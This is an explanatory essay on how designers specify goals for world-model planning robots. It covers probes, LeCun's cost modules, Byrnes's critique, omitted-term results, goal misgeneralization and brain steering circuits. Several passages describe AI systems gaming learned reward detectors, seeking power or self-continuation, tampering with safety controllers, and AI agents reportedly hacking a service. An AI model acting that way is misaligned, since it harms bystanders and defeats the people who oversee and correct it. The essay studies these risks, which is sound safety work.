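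So far this works in discrete worlds where nothing happens by chance, and agreement with past moves doesn't guarantee that the system is right about objects it has never touched. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) handles chance, such as a zombie that chases the player erratically. Its program consists of separate laws, each with a condition and a range of possible effects, and it beat an earlier code-writing method in 16 of 23 scenarios. However, it receives the objects and their properties as structured text, so it doesn't have to locate them itself.

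### Finding the concept after training

Most capable robot models have neither named concepts nor readable code. Engineers can still look for a concept with a linear probe. They photograph the table a few thousand times, record where the cup is in each picture, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat y = w^\top z + b$$

predicts the cup's position $y$ from the latent representation $z$. The weights define a direction in the latent representation. If $y$ is the degree to which the cup is in the box, a planner can use $-w^\top \hat z_H$ as its cost and look for plans whose predicted result lies furthest along that direction.

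Locating the intended concepts inside a trained model can work well. Andreoni and colleagues fitted a linear probe to LeWM, which had never received the concepts' names. The probe recognized the concepts in single images as accurately as the named outputs of their own model did. LeWM was less accurate only when it had to predict many steps ahead.

Sometimes the trained model doesn't represent the intended thing. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a pushing task with several small objects, on which LeWM succeeded in under 1% of trials. A scripted controller that could read the simulator's state solved every level, so the task was possible. Probes could not recover the position of the pusher or the objects from LeWM's latent representation. A cup that fills little of the frame could be missing from the representation in the same way, and then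 an objective defined on that representation could not refer to the cup.

A successful probe can also mislead. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a large enough network with random weights will also pass, because some combination of its many arbitrary features will track almost anything. They drew 10,000 scenes with people and animals in each of two visual styles and trained probes to find their positions. With DINOv3, a trained vision network, the average correlation between predicted and true position was 0.91, but it fell to 0.65 when they applied the same probes to the other style. With an untrained network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23.

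The directions partly carry over, and do so better than chance features. But correlation ignores scale, which often matters for an objective. The usual measure that includes scale is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Across styles it fell as low as −58.8. After the researchers rescaled the probes with labeled pictures from the new style, it rose to 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A distorted scale might not matter if a planner only has to move the cup further into the box, but it would matter if the planner has to weigh the cup's position against a risk to someone's hand, because the distortion changes how much of one it gives up for the other.

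Studies of other networks found similar losses. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the $R^2$ of probes for two statistical quantities dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 and 0.34 on data unlike the training data. The paper warns that after such a drop, the representation may have become worse, or the new data may contain less information, as when a room is too dark for anyone to see the cup. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested which explanation applied to probes that judge whether a language model's answer is correct. New probes trained on the new data still did well, so the information was present and its relation to the network's numbers had changed. Engineers who move the arm to another workplace will therefore probably need to collect new labels there.

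### Re-aiming a system that is already trained

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* proposed a more ambitious use of the same tools. Someone had pointed out to him that many elaborate plans for aligning AI assume excellent tools for reading a network's internals. He argued that with tools that good, people could do something simpler. *The pointer resolution problem* sets out the steps: find the network's internal concept for the intended target, find its internal search process, and connect that process to the concept.

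Half of this is easy in a planning robot, because engineers built the search as a separate part. A trained policy may contain no such part, or it may have several mechanisms that share the job. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives an early example of the second case. It studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze and identified 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese's position. Editing one channel could make the network head for a chosen square. A normalized measure of how likely it was to follow the path there averaged 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network evidently had other ways of tracking cheese that the study had not found. In a robot, any mechanisms left unedited would still steer it toward the old goal.

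Recent robot results are stronger, but they concern task success. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) records a policy's internal activity during successful and failed attempts, then adjusts that activity toward the successful pattern while the robot works. Average success rose by 20% in simulation and 40% on real robots. The method worked with three types of policy and transferred between some tasks. The relevant activity spanned several dimensions, which would explain why adding a single direction does less. COAST makes a robot better at what its training already counted as success, so it doesn't show that designers can direct a policy toward a concept they choose.

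Evidence about named concepts comes mostly from language models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tried to predict whether adding a concept's direction would change a model's output as intended. Probes that read a single internal state lost 9 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the concept was new. A method that measured how the added direction spread through the network lost less accuracy. Kutluozen and colleagues expect steering directions in vision networks to fail in unfamiliar scenes for the same reasons as their probes, but they have not tested this. Such a test would be useful because a robot most needs its representation of a hand to be reliable in unusual situations.

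### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

This search would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Under this hypothesis, different learners, including people and machines, tend to settle on similar concepts because the same summaries of the world are useful to all of them. A capable world model would then contain something close to the concept "cup" even if nobody had deliberately put it there. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share a variable, but it doesn't establish how often real concepts meet those conditions.

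Some of the experiments above support the hypothesis, although none was designed to test it. LeWM learned recognizable versions of concepts that people had chosen separately. Kutluozen and colleagues examined six vision networks, some trained with category labels, some with captions and some with images alone. In all six, the positions of people and animals accounted for more of the variation in the network's numbers after training than before.

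The same study gives reasons for doubt. Even after training, those positions accounted for only 18% to 28% of the variation in DINOv3, depending on how the researchers summarized its output. Larger versions of the network located things more accurately but used a smaller share of their numbers to do so. On two standard collections of simple images, the known factors accounted for a smaller share in trained networks than in untrained ones. LeWM's failure with small objects shows that a learner can miss a concept obvious to anyone looking at the scene.

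Position is also about the most favorable case for the hypothesis, since it is visible in most frames and helps to predict the next one. These experiments barely address the harder question of whether a network forms a usable concept of "hurt" or "careful". *The pointer resolution problem* suggests that such concepts may exist in the network but be too fuzzy to serve as a target.

### When the person's concept has no counterpart

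In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what he wants by asking him to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he rarely hears about. Unless the pictures draw his attention to it, he ranks that world about the same as one without a genocide, although he would much prefer the one without. His preference is about what is happening in the world as he understands it, and the pictures show only some of that.

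The labels used to train a probe can be wrong in the same way as the teacher's diamond labels. If a person labels a cup with a hidden crack as intact, the probe is trained to classify such cups as intact.

The person's concept may also match nothing in the machine's model. Suppose the cup belonged to the person's grandmother and an identical one stands next to it. Distinguishing the two doesn't help a model predict the next few seconds of video, so a model trained to do that may have no direction for a probe to find. A sticker on the grandmother's cup would give the encoder something to detect, but the objective would then be about the sticker. If the person values the cup because it is lucky, the problem is harder, because luck isn't in the world either and a more accurate model still wouldn't represent it.

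Designers can often replace a concept the model lacks with one it has, such as the cup that was on the left when the task began. They must decide whether the person would accept the replacement, which they can't determine by examining the network.

The methods differ in how much preparation they take, and also in how easily people would notice a failure.

| Method | What it needs | What it can express | How failure shows |
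|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | A photograph of the finished scene | One complete view, including incidental details | The arm moves unrelated objects, or success drops when colors change; a doctored image looks normal |
| Target coordinates | A network trained to convert poses into latents | Where chosen objects should be | The arm reaches the coordinates but ignores everything left unstated |
| Named concepts with logic | A complete concept list and, so far, complete rules | Readable conditions over time, without an order of importance | The formula comes out true while the picture shows otherwise |
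| Object slots | A slot that someone has matched to the object | Changes to one object, if its slot is clean | The mask covers two objects or half of one |
| Program code | A predictable, discrete world, or objects supplied as text | Any test that a programmer can write over the listed objects | A wrong prediction exposes the error; objects never tried give no warning |
| Probe used as a cost | Labeled examples from each new setting | Any labeled quantity that the latent contains | The reading looks normal but is wrong; only new labels reveal it |
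| Steering a trained policy | Access to the network's internal activity | A shift toward a recorded pattern or a concept's direction | Behavior changes only partly, and the old goal still has some influence |

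## Writing the priorities by hand

Even when designers can find the cup, the box and a hand in the world model, they still need a function that ranks possible outcomes. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) set out the best-known plan for writing that function by hand in a machine that learns almost everything else. LeCun preferred this to programming each behavior separately because an objective is easier to engineer than a complete behavior, and a machine that searches for ways to meet an objective can find another route when someone moves the box.

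### A fixed cost and a trained critic

In LeCun's design, a cost module converts each perceived or predicted state $s$ into a single number, which he calls the agent's discomfort:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost. Engineers hard-wire these terms, and training never changes them. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low battery charge. He also suggests curiosity and social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. The terms $TC_j$ make up the critic, a trained part that predicts future intrinsic cost.

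The critic is useful because a planner can forecast only a short way ahead. Suppose a plan leaves the cup at the edge of the table, and any fall would come after the forecast ends. The system's memory holds ten earlier cases, with a later cost of 100 in the four where the cup fell and 0 in the other six. A critic trained to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the later cost will give the cup's position a cost of 40, which makes the planner less likely to leave it there.

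Dawid and LeCun add that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. But in the training method LeCun describes, the critic learns only to predict the later intrinsic cost. A norm against reaching across someone's plate would affect the critic only if breaking the norm tended to trigger a hard-wired term, such as one that detects annoyance. Concern for people therefore has to start in the hard-wired terms.

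LeCun wants that part closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. But the configurator, a separate module that prepares the system for each task, sets the weights $u_i$. If it lowered the weight on striking a hand from 10,000 to 10, the hard-wired formula would be unchanged, but the system would penalize striking a hand no more than missing a delivery. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments of this kind could make the basic drives, including any safety terms, hard to control. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

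### Guardrails along the whole path

In a later lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost by purpose. A task objective $T$ measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives $G_i$ are fixed terms meant to ensure safety, and they apply to every state along the way:

$$\min_{a_{1:H}} \; T(\hat s_H) + \sum_{k=1}^{H} \sum_i G_i(\hat s_k).$$

If the arm swings into someone's hand on its second movement and puts the cup in the box on its fifth, the task objective gives the same score as if the arm had gone safely around the hand. The guardrails add a penalty at the second movement. LeCun also proposes planning at several levels of detail, with guardrails at each level.

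Because the planner adds these costs to the task cost, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail. Suppose a delivered cup is worth 10 points and striking a person carries a penalty of 10,000. A hurried plan that raises the chance of delivery from 40% to 90% gains 5 points on average, so the planner will choose it if it raises the risk of a strike by less than 1 in 2,000. A larger penalty lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. Designers may want some trade-off, since an arm allowed no risk could hardly move, but they should know how much risk their numbers allow for a given gain.

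In his slides, LeCun promises systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". AMI Labs, which he co-founded, similarly describes on its website a new breed of AI systems that "are controllable and safe" and plan "subject to safety guardrails". The company has said little about products. Its vice president for world models described a "research and building phase" in September 2026, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

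Researchers have demonstrated the task half of the formula well. The robot arms in RoboJEPA and S-JEPA planned their way to goals that people chose, and newer models of this family plan faster and more reliably. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks involving contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks, with planning 32 times faster. These results support calling such systems "controllable" in a limited sense, because a person can change the goal and the planner pursues the new one. They are little evidence that the systems are "safe", because the cost functions in the RoboJEPA and S-JEPA trials measured progress toward a goal and would not have protected a bystander's hand.

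### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that an architecture like LeCun's might lead to a kind and controllable machine. But he thinks the missing part of the design is the hard part, because nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to get such a machine.

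A simple drive to avoid low battery charge gives a robot a reason to secure its own access to power if it predicts that people might not recharge it. A pain term gives it a similar reason to control anything that could damage it, including people. Curiosity has the same problem, though it may be indispensable for learning. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes curiosity as trying actions whose outcome is uncertain, and compares it to infants throwing toys from a highchair to watch them fall. A robot arm could run the same experiment by pushing a cup off a table, and a curiosity term alone would not account for who owns the cup.

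According to Byrnes, removing these three drives would not solve the problem, because useful goals create the same incentives. A machine that wants to design a better solar cell also does better if it stays switched on and has more resources. The fact that people have hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues is little reassurance, because most people also care about others for their own sake, and someone who doesn't may cooperate only while it benefits them.

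So the intrinsic cost needs a term for kindness. LeCun gives only a few phrases, such as finding praise rewarding, and Byrnes tries to turn them into something an engineer could build. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The engineers add the first four ratings, subtract the fifth, and train a network to predict the total. Then they freeze the network and install it as a hard-wired term.

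Byrnes imagines people strapped into beds on a permanent heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping it running. The ratings on the five questions would be 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, for a total of 40 with equal weights and the last rating subtracted. A pleasant afternoon in which two colleagues chat near the robot and one stubs a toe might get 7, 6, 8, 3 and 2, for a total of 22. The formula ranks the first scene far above the second even if the network judges both correctly, because the questions leave out health, freedom and much else. Byrnes doesn't argue that a robot would necessarily pursue the first scene.

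The network will also make mistakes, because its training video shows ordinary scenes from early in the robot's life and the planner may later consider very different ones. Byrnes's example is a robot that gets a good score from films of happy people, starts making its own films, and discovers that certain odd textures push the score higher. The term is hard-wired only in the sense that the network no longer changes, so its errors remain.

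Even with a perfect intrinsic cost, the critic could still be wrong. It learns from costs the robot has already encountered, and a planner looking for the lowest-cost future will tend to find futures whose cost the critic underestimates. A critic trained on cups standing on tables might assign almost no cost to a cup hanging from the lamp cord, because it has never learned what happens next. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but expects the simplest versions of this remedy to stop the machine from learning or inventing anything.

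Different parts of this argument apply to different machines. An arm that plans only five movements ahead is unlikely to secure its own power supply. But the worry about the kindness detector applies to any machine that has a trained network and a search, as today's arms do.

### What defenders can answer

A commenter on Byrnes's post correctly objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes as input the state estimated by the perception module or predicted by the world model, not pixels. A film of happy people might then be less of a problem, since a good world model should represent a screen differently from a roomful of people. Byrnes concedes that the detector's errors might become less serious, but expects labeling to get harder. If someone feels physically well but is deeply distressed, the right label depends on which of the two a latent representation encodes, and the person labeling it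 can't tell. The latents also change as the world model learns, while the cost that takes them as input is supposed to stay fixed.

Roman Leventov, another commenter, answered this last point by treating "immutable" as "very slow to change". Engineers could freeze the upper levels of the world model within each version of the machine and update them together with the cost, perhaps only every five years, so that detectors and people's understanding could keep up. That would work for an arm at a fixed station, but it would give up much of the advantage of a machine that learns about its surroundings while it operates.

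LeCun relies more on ordinary engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed test environments. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

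The comparison partly holds for a planning machine. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that engineers could inspect an explicit plan before the robot carries it out and reject any that passes through a catastrophic state. Safety work on such machines will probably resemble the work on self-driving cars, according to the post, with heavy testing, simulation and backup systems. If engineers find that the arm clips elbows, they can add a term that penalizes this and test again.

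But LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, the request left out something that the people who wrote it cared about, and they relied on the test environment to make up for it. A better test environment would help, but the objective would still lack the missing term. LeCun and Byrnes mainly disagree about whether such omissions show up while they are small and reversible. LeCun expects gradual progress, with time to fix each fault. Byrnes doubts that engineers could simply patch this fault, even with a small reproducible example, because nobody knows how to make a trained network reliable on inputs that a search has selected to fool it. He would settle the cost function before developing the rest of the design.

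Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes adding an Altruism Controller, which records how much the social and self-serving terms normally contribute to the score of each kind of plan. Saving power might normally dominate the choice of a wrist movement, while people's well-being dominates the plan for a day. For example, if social terms usually account for 80% of the score of a day's plan but only 15% of a new one's, the controller flags the new plan and makes the system replan at a higher level.

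This could catch a plan in which battery charge outweighs everything else, but not the heroin scene, where nearly all of the score comes from the social terms. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that the design is not provably safe. He also suggests critics trained to judge plans by the standards of ethics, science and other disciplines. A commenter replied that they had no idea what code would correspond to that description. Leventov's follow-up, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* (2023), proposes modifying the architecture so that the agent's plans conform to the world model, and so the values, of a language-model-based "exemplary actor". That may be easier to build, but the priorities would then come from training.

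### What an omitted term does

The heroin scene scores well because the formula omits things people value. A simpler example shows why omitting something valuable can do more than leave it to chance.

Suppose a robot has 10 hours of battery a day. It spends $x$ hours packing cups and $y$ hours clearing broken pieces from the floor where people walk, with $x + y = 10$. People value both jobs, and the value of a day to them is $U = \ln x + \ln y$. Halving the time for either job always lowers $U$ by the same amount, so $U$ falls without limit as that time approaches zero. The designers score the robot only on packing.

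| Hours packing (the score) | Hours clearing the floor | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first a higher score also means a better day, so early tests would look encouraging. Past the midpoint, a higher score no longer means a better day. Clean floors don't lower the robot's score, but cleaning them takes time it could use to raise the score, so a thorough optimizer stops cleaning altogether.

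Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the world has several attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources are fully used, more of one means less of another. The agent's score rises with some attributes and omits at least one. If the agent keeps improving its score and settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, which increases its score.

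Whether this is a disaster depends on people's utility. If the value of the day were $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the day the robot ranks highest would be worth 3.16 and the best possible day 4.47, a tolerable loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the ignored attributes must cause a loss that no amount of the scored attributes can make up for, as with the logarithm.

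The result depends on competition for resources. If someone else cleared the floor, or if the robot's battery outlasted the supply of cups, the missing term would do no harm. The result also describes where an agent ends up if it can keep improving, and a weak planner may stop long before that. An arm that plans a few seconds ahead is unlikely to drive anything in its workplace to a minimum, so a harmless omission can become harmful when engineers improve the planner.

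Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the agent to hold constant the attributes its score leaves out, which requires it to know what they are. The other is for people to keep revising the score as they see the results. For example, a supervisor who noticed the floor getting worse on the third day could add a term for its condition. LeCun insists on an intrinsic cost that nobody can modify, which would rule out such revisions if engineers took it literally.

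### Putting priorities in strict order

Designers who dislike exchange rates between hands and cups could rank their priorities instead. In a strict ordering, a lower priority counts only when plans tie on every higher one. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics work roughly this way, since a robot must obey orders except where that would conflict with the law against harming people. If $R$ is the probability of striking someone and $V$ is the chance of delivering the cup, plan $a$ beats plan $b$ when

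$$R(a) < R(b), \quad\text{or}\quad R(a) = R(b) \;\text{ and }\; V(a) > V(b).$$

When outcomes are certain, this is easy to apply, and ordinary weights can often have the same effect. If all the cups delivered in a day are worth at most 10 points in total, a penalty of 11 points per strike ensures that no number of deliveries that day can justify a strike.

Uncertainty breaks the scheme, because two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal.

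| Plan | Estimated chance of striking someone | Chance of delivering the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver slowly | 12 in a million | 95% |
| Stay still | 10 in a million | 0% |
| Fold up in the corner | 9 in a million | 0% |

An arm with strictly ordered priorities folds up in the corner. The lower priority has no influence, and the choice depends on differences in risk of a few millionths, which are much smaller than the likely error of any trained detector. If a more capable machine could lower the risk a little further by locking people out of the room, the ordering would favor that over any number of deliveries.

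One possible repair is to count small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose the arm ignores differences in risk of up to 0.001. Plan A has no risk and never delivers, plan B has a risk of 0.0008 and delivers half the time, and plan C has a risk of 0.0016 and delivers 90% of the time. B ties with A on risk and beats it on delivery. C beats B in the same way. But A beats C, because 0.0016 is too large a difference to ignore. None of the three plans is best, so the arm's choice depends on the order in which it compares them.

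A fixed limit avoids the circle. If the arm rejects every plan with a risk above 0.001 and then maximizes delivery, it chooses B. This is the same as the cost threshold in constrained planning, and designers would probably do better with it than with a strict ordering. They still have to choose the limit, and it has to cover the whole period of use. An arm that takes a risk of 0.001 on each of 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of striking someone at least once. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 tasks below 0.001 requires a risk of about one in a million per task. To confirm that by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million trials without a strike.

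### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A policy can go wrong even when the formula is exactly what the designers meant, because training can produce a network that competently pursues something else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, which was the intended goal. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its abilities had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training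 levels made this failure much less common.

Whether a few such levels are enough can depend on the training objective. Training on average reward can result in a policy that always carries the cup to the left end of the table, because the box is so rarely anywhere else. More recently, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training that minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the policy gets. The left-end policy has a regret of up to 1 when the box is elsewhere, however rarely that happens. A policy that looks for the box has almost no regret in any situation, so this kind of training favors it.

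They proved that a policy close to the optimum by this measure can't have misgeneralized in their sense, then tested the idea in grid worlds. Training on randomly drawn levels produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. Methods that select high-regret levels did better, though they did not always find the right policy. The method also needs a simulator that can generate the situation that exposes the wrong goal, so measuring regret won't reveal the mistake if nobody thought to let the box move.

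A planner with a written cost avoids the basic form of this problem, since it evaluates the cost every time it acts. But practical designs reintroduce trained policies. A fast policy that learns to copy the planner at tables with the box on the left could learn the left-end rule, even though the planner never had it. Balestriero's LeWAM trains one network to predict states and generate actions, and its planner evaluates actions sampled from that network. If all the sampled movements lead to the left end of the table, the planner can only choose the best of them, even if its cost is correct.

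### What people can and can't write down

The most dependable hand-written priorities are limits on the machine's own movements. A speed limit needs no world model, because engineers can prevent the planner from considering faster commands. It also protects a person's hand even if the machine fails to recognize it. The energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, so lowering the top speed from 1 meter per second to 0.25 cuts the maximum collision energy to a sixteenth. A slow arm can still trap someone's fingers against the box, so designers would also limit its force.

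Forbidden zones are nearly as good if people can give their boundaries in coordinates and the arm's joint sensors can locate the gripper. Measurable targets, such as a temperature or a number of cups on a shelf, are also easy to write. They are riskier because the machine may be able to influence the measurement, and because a target, unlike a limit, can lead the planner to use up things the score doesn't count.

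| Priority | What people can write | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Move no faster than 0.25 meters per second | The whole rule | Choosing the number |
| Keep the gripper out of a marked region | The whole rule | Hazards that move |
| Stop above a certain force | The whole rule | Harm that needs little force |
| Put ten cups on the shelf | The target and its weight | A reliable count, and everything the target omits |
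| Stay half a meter away from people | The distance | A trained detector for people |
| Don't hurt or upset anyone | A name for the term | A definition, a detector and a weight |

LeCun's list of drives for a robot divides in the same way. Engineers could write the terms for force, heat and power consumption today, because these have units and instruments to measure them, unlike joy, praise and pain in other people. Byrnes's attempt to write terms for that second group ended with people rating video frames and a network learning from the ratings, so a trained model of human judgment replaced the intended hand-written formula.

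## How brains combine built-in drives with a learned model

Animals are general learners with some priorities built in. People have to learn what a cup or a colleague is, but they don't have to be taught to dislike pain or enjoy company. Genes can't specify which neurons will represent a colleague, because those neurons take on that role only through experience. Even so, an inborn wish for approval eventually makes a colleague's praise pleasant. Designers of learning systems face the same difficulty when they try to connect an objective to a network's unlabeled numbers, so knowing how brains do it would help them.

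Byrnes learned neuroscience largely to answer this question. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he calls it a symbol grounding problem. The "symbols" are concepts in a learned model, and something has to connect them to the right inborn reactions.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It starts with learning rules and a general wiring plan but no knowledge, so its first outputs are useless. It then builds a world model by finding patterns in sensory input. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits whose logic comes from the genome. Some of these circuits produce reflexes directly, and others supply the drives and reward signals that shape learning.

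One group of cells in the hypothalamus shows how elaborate a built-in circuit can be, even without any concept of particular foods such as sandwiches. When an animal is short of food, these cells produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes they use, fit this division fairly well. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions contain the most types of neuron. They argue that this is because a general learner can grow by repeating the same unit, while swallowing, thirst and mating each need their own circuit. The atlases are independent evidence, but Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring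 the idea of two subsystems, so their interpretation is not independent.

### What newborns respond to

At birth the cortex can't yet recognize anything, so the steering subsystem needs its own cruder sensory systems. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes one of them, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, as a mostly innate visual system that quickly detects cues for motion, faces and threats.

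Experiments on newborns suggest that brains have built-in detectors for faces and for animal movement. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) moved head-shaped patterns past 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow scrambled features or a blank outline. They had had almost no chance to learn what a face looks like. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a walking hen, but this preference extended to points that moved like a cat.

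A detector this crude can still be useful if it is usually right in the animal's natural surroundings. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it around. In nature the object is almost always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that an inborn detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours, and that learning then stops permanently. He says he hasn't read the imprinting research deeply enough to know whether this is right.

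### How any face becomes one person

The predictor links the two subsystems. It takes in the activity of many learned patterns and estimates what one steering signal is about to do. The signal's actual value then serves as the correct answer. Byrnes compares one version to a linear probe, the tool engineers use to find concepts in a trained network, except that inborn circuits supply the labels. He calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks there may be hundreds or more, each for a different signal.

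A simple predictor could work like this:

$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(s-p)\,x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 when learned pattern $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is that pattern's weight, $p$ is the prediction, $s$ is the inborn signal, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the signal is stronger than predicted, the weights of all the active patterns go up.

In one example, a baby's inborn face detector directs its attention to whoever is leaning over the crib, giving the cortex plenty of chances to learn one caregiver's face, voice and smell as a distinct pattern. The caregiver feeds and holds the baby, and inborn circuits respond to the milk and warmth with a comfort signal of 1. A lamp is on during every feed, but also once between feeds, when nothing comforting happens. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weights change as follows.

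| Feeds so far | Comfort predicted from the caregiver | Comfort predicted from the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

After 20 feeds, the caregiver's voice from the next room produces nearly the full prediction of comfort, even with no face in view and no milk. If inborn circuits treat predicted comfort as good, crawling toward the voice becomes rewarding, and later so does planning a visit. The face detector has helped produce an attachment to one person, although it can't distinguish that person from anyone else.

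Byrnes sketches a similar explanation for shyness. An inborn circuit responds to a nearby adult with fear unless the predictors predict safety. At a first meeting they make no specific prediction, so the child is frightened and the predictors learn to predict fear. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the fear subsides and the predictors learn to predict safety instead.

A reader of Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) objected that this kind of learning would attach feelings to far too many things. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, people don't usually become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the bike does become weak evidence of danger, probably too weak to notice, and that later encounters with harmless bikes would erase that association. The lamp in the table likewise gains some value at first and then loses it.

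But this depends on the lamp sometimes being on without a feed, so the baby needs varied experience as well as inborn signals. If the baby only ever encountered the lamp and the caregiver together, the two weights would each settle at 0.5, and further feeding would not separate them. A robot trained with the box nearly always at the left end of the table has the same problem.

### The lever that predicted salt

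The baby values the caregiver because the caregiver has comforted it in the past. In rats, a change in the body can make a learned cue attractive even when all of the rat's past experiences with that cue were unpleasant.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of a wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall, but approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

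The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that reproduce the effects of severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Until then, salt this strong had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

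When the rats received the salt water again later that day, they showed signs of pleasure, such as licking their paws, 40 times as often as before. After several days with free access to salt, they again found the lever partly repellent.

If the lever's value had depended only on past rewards, the rats would have needed to taste the salt again before they wanted it. Robinson and Berridge use a formula with a second ingredient. Leaving out its term for later events, the value of a cue is

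$$\tilde V = r + \log \kappa ,$$

where $r$ is the value learned in the past and $\kappa$ represents the animal's present state. In the state in which the rat learned, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the old value stands. If $r$ is −2 and salt hunger raises $\kappa$ to 50, the value becomes about +1.9. But a $\kappa$ that applied to every cue would have made the third lever attractive too. Something must have connected the new state to salt in particular.

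In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, Byrnes proposes that the lever produces the same learned prediction, that salt is coming, whatever state the rat is in, and that an inborn circuit treats this prediction as bad when the body has enough salt and as good when it doesn't. This resembles a planner whose cost function engineers can replace without retraining the world model. A system that stored only a forecast of total cost, as the critic in LeCun's design does, would have kept rating the lever as bad until it had new experience.

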